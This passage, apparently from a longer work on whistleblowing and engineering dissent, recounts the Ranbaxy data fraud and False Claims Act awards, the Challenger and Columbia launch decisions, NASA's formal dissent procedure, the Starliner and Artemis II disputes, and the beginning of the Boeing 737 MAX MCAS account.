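None of these bodies could settle how good the drug was. The European Union approved deferiprone in 1999. The FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whom existing treatments did not help enough, and Canada followed in 2015. The American label carries the FDA's strongest form of warning, about a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The dispute in 1996 was about a different risk.

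These approvals do not prove Olivieri wrong, because a drug can fail some patients and still be worth having for others who lack a good alternative. Her right to warn did not depend on whether she was correct, because patients need to know what their doctor suspects while they are deciding whether to stay in a trial. Regulators took years to reach their conclusions.

### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

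The FDA can reanalyse the data a company submits, but it cannot easily tell from the files whether someone invented the data. Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, exploited this weakness. A generic manufacturer wins approval largely by submitting test results which show that its copy matches the original and does not decay on the shelf.

Dinesh Thakur ran research information at Ranbaxy. By his account, his manager, Rajinder Kumar, asked him in 2004 to check the data behind the company's drug applications, and his team found fabricated results in filings to regulators in many countries. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board. The committee did not report them to the regulators, and Kumar resigned soon afterwards. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August, at first under a false name. Business Standard reported that when the case became public, he said "Ranbaxy's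 management was notified of these widespread problems".

In 2008 the FDA barred about 30 Ranbaxy drugs from the United States, and the next year it accused the company of falsifying data and test results. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013) describes these as selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, failing to report that drugs did not meet specifications, and lying to the government. Under American law, a drug made under inadequate quality controls is "adulterated" even if it is not contaminated. The parent company replied that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

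Thakur's complaint was easier to prove than Scolnick's doubt or Olivieri's warning, because investigators could visit a factory and ask to see the tests that Ranbaxy said it had done, instead of having to interpret an ambiguous trial.

### How the False Claims Act pays insiders

Thakur could also sue Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has knowingly caused it to pay a false claim. Public health programmes had paid for Ranbaxy drugs that did not meet their specifications.

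The insider files the complaint under seal, so the company does not see it, and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The department investigates, often for years, and decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the insider normally receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. If it declines and the insider pursues the case and wins, the share is 25% to 30%. Companies have a strong reason to settle, because a court can order them to pay three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The act also forbids retaliation and allows a dismissed employee to seek reinstatement and double back pay.

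Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, which RTTNews breaks down into one criminal part and two civil parts. Thakur could claim a share of only the civil money. The $48.6 million that newspapers reported was his share of the federal government's civil part, but eHealth quotes his lawyers as saying he would also receive 21% of what the participating states recovered.

| Part of the settlement | Amount | Thakur's share |
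|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine and forfeiture | $150 million | None |
| Civil payment to the federal government | $231.8 million | $48.6 million (21%) |
| Civil payment to the states | $118.2 million | Up to $24.8 million, at 21% |
| Total | $500 million | $48.6 million to $73.4 million |

An award of this size can replace a career's earnings, so it gives a whistleblower an alternative to continued employment that most dissenters lack. But an insider whose case fails gets nothing, and Thakur waited almost eight years for his award after first writing to the FDA. Drug-fraud whistleblowers in one interview study said the money had not been their motive. Even so, the hope of a share of the money leads lawyers to take cases that an employee could not otherwise afford to bring.

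The act rewards proof of fraud, so a Merck scientist with doubts about naproxen would have needed to show that the company knowingly made false statements that led the government to pay, which might have been possible. In 2011 Merck pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and paid a criminal fine of $321.6 million. It paid another $628.4 million to settle civil claims, including allegations that it had misled state health programmes about the drug's heart risk, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*.

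A law of this kind would have done little for Olivieri. She was reporting a medical risk, and in 1996 deferiprone was still an experimental drug that no government was paying Apotex to supply.

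## The Challenger launch decision, 1985–1988

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. Their managers at first backed them, then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, produced by a commission under former secretary of state William Rogers, traced the loss to a failed joint in the right-hand booster.

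### The joint and the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. The cases met at field joints, where the rim of one fitted into a slot in the other. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep hot gas in. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup.

A test in 1977 showed that the metal parts moved apart under pressure, although Thiokol had expected them to close up. The rings therefore had to spring outward fast enough to follow the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause serious trouble. In December 1982 Marshall stopped counting the secondary ring as a dependable backup, and a few months later NASA waived its rule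 requiring one.

Cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between two plates and moved the plates slightly apart, as the joint would move in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The company expected the secondary ring to seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

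Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. In February 1984, NASA raised the air pressure it used to check field joints for leaks. The Rogers Commission found that more than half of all missions from then on came back with damage or leakage in those joints. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. In January 1985, after an exceptional cold spell in Florida, a shuttle flew with its rings at about 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it.

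That April the primary O-ring in a different kind of joint, at the nozzle, never sealed, and hot gas burned into the backup ring. Marshall put a formal constraint on further launches, which its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived for six flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, said that treating each safe return as a reason to accept the risk again was like playing Russian roulette.

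### Boisjoly's memorandum

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, on 31 July 1985. He warned that if the nozzle joint's failure were repeated in a field joint, it was "a jump ball" whether that joint would hold, and that people would die if it did not. He asked for a team to work solely on the problem. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* quotes an obituary that describes the memorandum as a warning about cold weather. The passages the commission printed are about the nozzle failure and do not mention temperature.

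On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical problem but that it was safe to keep flying. Lund announced a task force the next day. Only eight to ten engineers were committed to it, and other departments slowed them with paperwork. Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the motors, opened a report in October with the word "HELP!" and wrote that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Boisjoly complained to management three days later. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He had told only other members of the team.

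Members of the team also helped make the problem look smaller. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a task force member, proposed that NASA close the O-ring problem, which would have ended its review before each flight. Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's booster motor project, forwarded the proposal. Russell knew nobody had fixed the joint. He told the commission he had written the proposal "because I was asked to do it", and understood that the request came from Marshall's director of engineering. Five days before Challenger flew, Marshall's records showed the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy later called an error.

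### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Early that afternoon, a NASA manager at Marshall was the first to raise the subject of the cold, asking Thiokol whether the forecast worried the company. Ebeling called the engineers together. They were alarmed because the rings would be far colder than on any earlier flight. Ebeling then phoned McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch. McDonald arranged a conference call and asked that Lund take part, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

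The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that a cold O-ring would seal too slowly, and later compared it to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". Someone asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. Another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

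George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, who also declined to recommend a launch. Mulloy answered that the data did not change the existing case for flying. By one widely quoted account, he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one.

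Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer, but the break lasted about thirty. Just before it began, McDonald urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as an argument for launching, so McDonald's position was probably less clear to listeners in Alabama than it later became.

In Utah, senior vice president Jerald Mason opened the discussion by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw they were persuading nobody. Boisjoly recalled that none of the roughly ten engineers in the room spoke for launching, but only he and Thompson kept arguing against it. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering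 hat and put on his management hat.

Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. The first argument did not address Boisjoly's main worry, that a cold ring might seal too late. The second relied on a backup that Marshall had stopped considering dependable in 1982.

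Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly later explained that he had already given his view and that managers were entitled to decide after weighing an engineer's advice.

Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald said that he refused to sign it and that Kilminster signed instead. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, which would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such papers. No one disputes that McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He added that there was ice on the launch pad and that rough seas were driving off the ships that recovered the boosters. He also said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him that the decision was not his concern.

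### Who could have stopped the launch

Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol, so its four managers could have stopped the launch by repeating their original recommendation against it. Several NASA officials could also have stopped or delayed it, but the most senior of them had not heard about the argument.

| Person | Position | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Jerald Mason and three other managers | Thiokol | Everything the engineers had said, including in the private discussion |
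| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | The first recommendation and the reversal, but not what was said off the line |
| George Hardy | Deputy director of science and engineering, Marshall | The same as Mulloy |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | The same as Mulloy; he chose not to tell Aldrich |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the formal launch chain | That some Thiokol staff had at first opposed launching below 53°F, and that the matter was settled |
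| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle program manager | Nothing about the O-ring dispute, though Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned him that night about the recovery ships |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | Nothing about the dispute |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director, Kennedy | Nothing about the dispute |

Mulloy said he had not told Aldrich because the issue was the booster project's responsibility and the project had settled it. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the Thiokol engineers were opposed. Both men were speaking after seven people had died, and they may have been less firm when deciding before the launch. McDonald and Boisjoly had no procedure for taking an objection past Mulloy and Reinartz. NASA wrote formal dissent rules only after it lost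 a second shuttle in 2003.

### Pressure from a customer, or years of accepted damage

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly agreed that managers had felt great pressure to launch. Lund provided the best evidence for this. He testified that contractors normally had to show NASA that a motor was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later.

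The next morning, another contractor raised a safety concern. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch pad might damage the shuttle's heat tiles, and one of its vice presidents told NASA that the company could not assure a safe flight. NASA officials did not treat this as an objection to launching. The ice did not cause the accident, and the commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also thought that NASA had again seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe.

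It is harder to show what kind of pressure changed the managers' minds. Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. Thiokol had a commercial reason to please NASA, and Boisjoly had warned in July that the company might lose the contract if it did not fix the seals. But a disaster would be worse for business than a delay, so the managers must have thought a disaster unlikely.

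The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first assumed that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules, but changed her mind after reading the commission's records in the National Archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She concluded that the commissioners had misunderstood the managers' technical language and that the managers had followed their usual procedures. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) treats the launch as a mistake rather than misconduct. Engineers and managers had responded to each new sign of damage with an analysis or a repair. As the shuttle kept returning, they came to accept damage that the design had never allowed for, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary by an American health agency, adds that she also blamed the way knowledge was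 scattered among secretive groups.

Her account fits the years before the launch well. In 1984, Marshall's engineers pressed for design changes, but Thiokol's engineers did not agree that a change was necessary. In its presentation after the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable. McDonald, who opposed the launch in January 1986, had asked NASA the month before to stop tracking the problem.

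By the summer of 1985, however, Boisjoly and Ebeling no longer accepted the damage as normal, and the normalisation of deviance cannot explain why their managers overruled them. Marshall also broke NASA's rules by not reporting launch constraints to the program manager's level. The Rogers Commission found that an 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage, which discussed temperature, had been reduced to a single chart that omitted temperature by the time it reached headquarters. Vaughan therefore better explains why the managers thought the flight was safe enough, while the commission's account is better on why they stopped listening to the people who disagreed.

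### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of evidence, put much of the blame on the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* he argued that none of their 13 charts compared O-ring damage with temperature, and that the engineers left out the flights without damage, which were needed to show any effect of cold. He drew a graph of damage against temperature himself and wrote that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it.

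Boisjoly, with Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), replied that the engineers could not have drawn the graph because they had ring temperatures for only two of the damaged flights. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and much other data in September 1985 but had received none of it. The four also accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, which could differ by 11°F, and of scoring total damage when the engineers' main fear was that gas would get past a ring that had not sealed.

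The engineers would have preferred to stop all flights until someone found the cause, according to Robison and colleagues, but NASA had already decided in August to keep flying. The engineers chose 53°F as the minimum launch temperature because it was the lowest they had experience with. Robison and colleagues concede that two flights made a weak statistical argument, but they argue that engineers facing a possible catastrophe should not need a strong one.

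Tufte was right that the pattern existed. The commission's comparison shows that field joints were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison. The reply is more convincing about whom to blame, although Boisjoly was defending his own work. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and they had asked for the data they lacked. Even a perfect graph would have had no data below 53°F, so Mulloy could still have argued about what happened at lower temperatures. If Thomas's testimony is right, hearing the recommendation would have been enough to persuade him, even without a graph.

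### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

McDonald, sitting at the back of a commission hearing, decided that NASA was leaving out the engineers' objection. He walked to the front and said that Thiokol had recommended against launching below 53°F. In LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald*, he recalled Rogers asking him to come down and repeat it. The commission then turned to the O-rings and the attempt to stop the launch.

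Thiokol removed McDonald from his job and from the team investigating the failure, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Allan McDonald, Thiokol engineer who refused to sign off on Challenger launch*. He called his new post a "non-job". Massachusetts congressman Edward Markey introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of McDonald and any other engineer who had spoken freely. KPBS's obituary of McDonald (2021) reports that the company then relented, while the U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* says that both houses of Congress passed the resolution. Thiokol made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. The new joints worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988, and McDonald stayed with the company until 2001.

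Boisjoly also testified, and colleagues shunned him for it. Markey's threat covered engineers like him as well as McDonald, but it could influence only the company's actions and couldn't change how his colleagues treated him. Boisjoly went on sick leave in 1986 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress and never returned to his job. He sued Thiokol, partly under the False Claims Act, and a federal court dismissed his claims in 1988. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility the same year, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

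## Columbia and NASA's formal dissent procedure, 2003–2026

In 1986, McDonald and Boisjoly had no way to appeal past Marshall's managers, and NASA's own engineers were little better off 17 years later. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and broke through the heat-shielding panels on the front edge of the left wing. During the first week of the flight, engineers tried repeatedly to get photographs of the wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

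### Three requests for a photograph

Engineers reviewing the launch film saw the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The Defense Department had telescopes and satellites that could photograph a shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three separate requests for such pictures.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
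|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale telephoned a Defense Department official on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at a contractor | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin telephoned another Defense Department official the same day |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, for the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that shuttle managers were not asking for outside help |

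Rocha was a NASA structural engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, which included NASA and contractor staff. He wrote to Shack, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He warned that without better pictures, the team's estimates might range from acceptable to horrible.

On the morning of 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard that people had approached the Defense Department. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They all said no, and NASA withdrew Hale's request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known its members wanted the pictures. According to one person's notes, she said that if they saw damage, "we couldn't do anything about it". The board found that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had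 been sure of the danger before the seventh day of the flight. 22 January was the seventh day, so only Page's request had come early enough.

A contractor's manager told the Debris Assessment Team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if the team had a "mandatory need". Most members could not tell investigators what that meant. To get pictures, the team had to show that the wing might be dangerously damaged, which it could not do without them.

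Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding his managers of the NASA safety posters that told staff to speak up. He never sent it. He told the board that he did not want to jump the chain of command, and that he had already raised the matter with Shack and would defer to management. The board says Rocha showed a printout to a colleague, while a NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that Rocha gave it to a supervisor.

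The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own managers. According to the board, Rocha declined because he thought nobody would change their mind without definitive data. A later NASA presentation describes the episode as a second attempt by Rocha to get pictures. Conte still raised his concern with a flight director, who checked, was told no again and called it "a dead issue".

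The team therefore had to estimate the damage without pictures, using a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat tiles were thick, but the engineers reasoned that it usually overestimated and concluded that the flight was safe. When they presented this on 24 January, so many colleagues came that people lined the hallway. They had dropped a slide in which they asked for pictures. A manager then cut their 40-minute briefing to about three minutes for Ham's meeting, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

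Two days later Rocha accepted the last part of the analysis and wrote that there was no danger to the flight, so he did not predict the loss of Columbia. He had correctly argued that the team could not know how bad the damage was without looking.

### Why the engineers kept quiet

The board found that NASA had asked engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe, as Marshall had asked Thiokol's engineers to do in 1986. It thought that a manager should have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." But foam had struck shuttles many times, and through the normalisation of deviance managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. Three months before Columbia's flight, a large piece of foam had damaged a booster on another shuttle. Managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. During that flight, Ham wrote in an email that the argument for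 continuing to fly had been "lousy".

Status also affected whom the managers believed. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist with an office in the shuttle program, assured them that the damage would require only repairs after landing. They believed him, although he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the carbon panels, which the foam had actually hit. Because Rocha's request came through the engineering directorate, managers thought it was something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

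Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. Others stayed silent because the subject was not their speciality. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Robert Daugherty wanted to simulate landings with two flat tyres. He and a colleague in Houston at first ruled this out because nobody had formally requested it. They then planned to run the simulations after hours because astronauts were training in the simulator. Daugherty shared the most worrying results only with his managers and a few engineers in Houston.

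After the accident, managers said that engineers had been obliged to speak up if they were worried. The board replied that managers had a corresponding and perhaps greater obligation to give them a workable way to do so. The board also criticized NASA's safety staff, who attended the meetings but mostly listened. The shuttle program paid for their work, so they depended on the managers they were supposed to check. Ham also had a conflict of interest, because a serious foam problem would have delayed the next mission, whose launch preparations she was due to manage.

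### Technical authority and formal dissent

The board recommended that NASA create an engineering authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical standard, and it would independently check whether a shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

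NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* says the agency adopted the first recommendation through officials called technical authorities. There are now separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. They work alongside a project but do not rely on its manager for funding, so a manager who wants to relax a standard to meet a launch date must persuade someone who is not responsible for meeting that date. NASA's decision memorandum *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) kept the separate funding and called for improvements to the dissent process.

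In 2003 NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center at Langley. Its engineers test and analyse problems for projects they do not run, and people like Daugherty can officially take concerns about another team's spacecraft there.

The third reform was a formal dissent channel. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as "a substantive disagreement with a decision or action" that someone considers contrary to NASA's best interests. It must be important enough to need "a timely review and decision by higher-level management". The requirement itself is in NASA's *NPR 7120.5F*, the agency's rules for managing spaceflight projects, and the process works as follows:

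1. The engineer argues the point in the project's ordinary meetings, where most disagreements should end.
2. If that fails, the engineer puts the objection in writing and asks for a formal dissent.
3. When there is time, both sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. In an emergency they can present these orally and write them up afterwards.
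4. The dissent goes to the next level of management. The technical authorities are responsible for guiding it through the process.
5. The manager who decides must record the decision and send it to the dissenter.
6. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to one level after another, up to the Administrator, who heads NASA.

Until 2020 NASA called a formal dissent a "Dissenting Opinion". In its *Dissenting Opinion Process* slides, NASA told staff that filing one was "a big deal" and that thinking another option was better was not enough reason to do so.

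The procedure would have addressed Rocha's stated reason for not sending his email, because it makes going over a manager's head an official step. Ham would also have learned who wanted the pictures and why. But an engineer still has to decide that the matter is serious enough, file the dissent and keep working with the same colleagues afterwards. Rocha was reluctant even to let Conte ask again on his behalf, and by 26 January he no longer thought the flight was in danger. A formal dissent would probably have had to come in the first few days, when he and his colleagues did not yet know NASA would refuse.

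### Starliner and the return of its crew

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, it leaked helium and several thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing argued that the capsule could still bring the two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, safely home. Some NASA staff doubted that anyone understood the thrusters well enough to rely on them.

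After ground tests in New Mexico and weeks of argument, NASA decided in August to bring the capsule back empty. It landed in September, after 93 days in space instead of the planned eight to 14, according to WOGX's *Boeing Starliner*. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

The people who opposed returning the crew on Starliner got their way, but when NASA published its investigation of the flight on 19 February 2026, its new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that disagreements over the crew's return had "deteriorated into unprofessional conduct". According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, one witness called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", and others described shouting, ignored dissent and people berating safety engineers with their microphones muted. Joey Roulette of Reuters reported that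 officials from Boeing and NASA had clashed in the meetings.

Some of the pressure dated from before the launch. Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, according to The Space Review. Witnesses also described a belief that managers in NASA's commercial crew program could succeed only if Starliner launched. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Isaacman blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", and that the investigation called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant". NASA did not at first classify the flight as a serious mishap. Isaacman attributed this to internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner’s botched astronaut flight* (2026).

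NASA had had a dissent procedure for well over a decade by then, but the meetings were still not civil. Colleagues can shout at a safety engineer even when separate funding protects the engineer's job from a project manager. The dissenters may have prevailed partly because NASA had another capsule available, whereas in 1986 Mulloy could have avoided the risk only by postponing Challenger's launch.

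### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 an uncrewed Orion capsule flew around the Moon on the Artemis I mission and returned with pieces missing from its heat shield. The public did not see pictures of the damage until NASA's inspector general published them in May 2024. Astronauts were due to fly on the next mission, Artemis II, with a nearly identical shield.

NASA concluded that Avcoat, the heat shield's material, was not porous enough. According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*, gas built up inside the shield as Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose and came down again, and the pressure cracked the shield and broke pieces off. NASA chose to keep the shield and change the capsule's path to make its descent more gradual. Howard Hu, the Orion program manager, told reporters to expect less loss of material than on Artemis I but "not zero", according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's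 last test*. Engineers also studied what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off completely.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent two decades as a NASA research scientist, thought this was not enough. He had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, partly to inspect the shuttle's heat protection. He told AccuWeather that he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen. Other critics objected that NASA had not changed the material or tested the shield again without a crew. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on NASA's independent review team, called it "a deviant heat shield" in an interview quoted by KEYT, but he believed the mission was safe enough to fly.

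Isaacman, who had become Administrator in December 2025, invited Camarda and Olivas to question NASA's engineers at headquarters on 8 January 2026. He let two reporters attend, including Eric Berger of Ars Technica, who described the meeting in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe*. The meeting lasted more than three hours, but Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. Camarda complained in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that he had expected a technical debate and was not allowed to present his case.

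The meeting made NASA's reasoning public. In *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, a blogger at Behind the Black who had opposed flying a crew was somewhat reassured by Berger's account. But critics were questioning a decision that Isaacman, the Administrator, had already made. Camarda no longer worked for NASA, and even an employee using the formal procedure would have had to make the final appeal to Isaacman.

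Artemis II launched on 1 April, carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down safely on 10 April. In October NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected.

A safe landing on its own is weak evidence against the critics. One of them told Scientific American before the flight that the mission would probably succeed, but put the risk of heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50. Even at the highest risk in that range, the heat shield had an 80% chance of holding. Someone who thought the true risk was equally likely to be one in 20 or one in 1,000 should, after one safe flight, lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to about 49%. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's managers mistakenly treated each safe return as evidence that O-ring damage or loose foam was harmless.

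The condition of the recovered shield is much better evidence. NASA had predicted that the new path would greatly reduce the damage, and by its own analysis the prediction was right. That counts against Camarda's technical objection, though it does not show whether NASA had tested the shield enough to be confident in January.

### What a formal dissent can change

The procedure works best when someone can settle the dispute with a measurement and has the authority to act on the result. A senior manager could have ordered photographs of Columbia's wing. A technical authority can refuse to waive a limit on a thruster's temperature, even if the project manager wants the waiver.

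The procedure may be harder to use for objections to budgets and schedules. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says that staff should interpret "the good of NASA" broadly, so an engineer could in principle file a dissent against a launch schedule. But a plan that looks reckless to an engineer may look to a manager like a reasonable risk to take to keep a program from being cancelled. Someone who objects to the whole strategy may be able to argue little more than that another plan would be better, and NASA said in its slides that this was not enough.

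NASA's dissent procedure goes no higher than the Administrator, but the White House and Congress make some of the decisions that matter most. The Columbia board traced both shuttle accidents partly to budgets and goals they had set. NASA had cut its safety staff to save money, and before Columbia's last flight it was working towards a February 2004 launch that would carry a major section of the space station. An engineer could have challenged the argument for flying with loose foam, but winning that argument would not have given the program more time or money. The board urged the White House and Congress to take responsibility for safety.

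## Boeing engineers and the 737 MAX

NASA funds its technical authorities separately so that a project manager cannot threaten their jobs, but Boeing employed and managed the engineers who checked its new airliners on the government's behalf. Several of these engineers knew of weaknesses in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and at least one mentioned them to colleagues. Congressional investigators found no sign that any of them told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator they represented. Two 737 MAXs crashed, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

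The fullest account of the plane's design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with the regulations.

### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically lowered it by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

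Sensors on either side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, pause and push again. Boeing had already put a safer version on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

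Boeing thought a malfunction was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor, because it expected pilots to recognise a known fault, called runaway stabilizer, and react in about four seconds. But in a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines, though no rule required it to.

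MCAS also became more powerful late in the plane's development. At first it worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the plane handled near a stall at low speed, managers let MCAS work at low speed too and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change but later told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted slowly.

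On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same plane because a third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer.

### The promise of no simulator training

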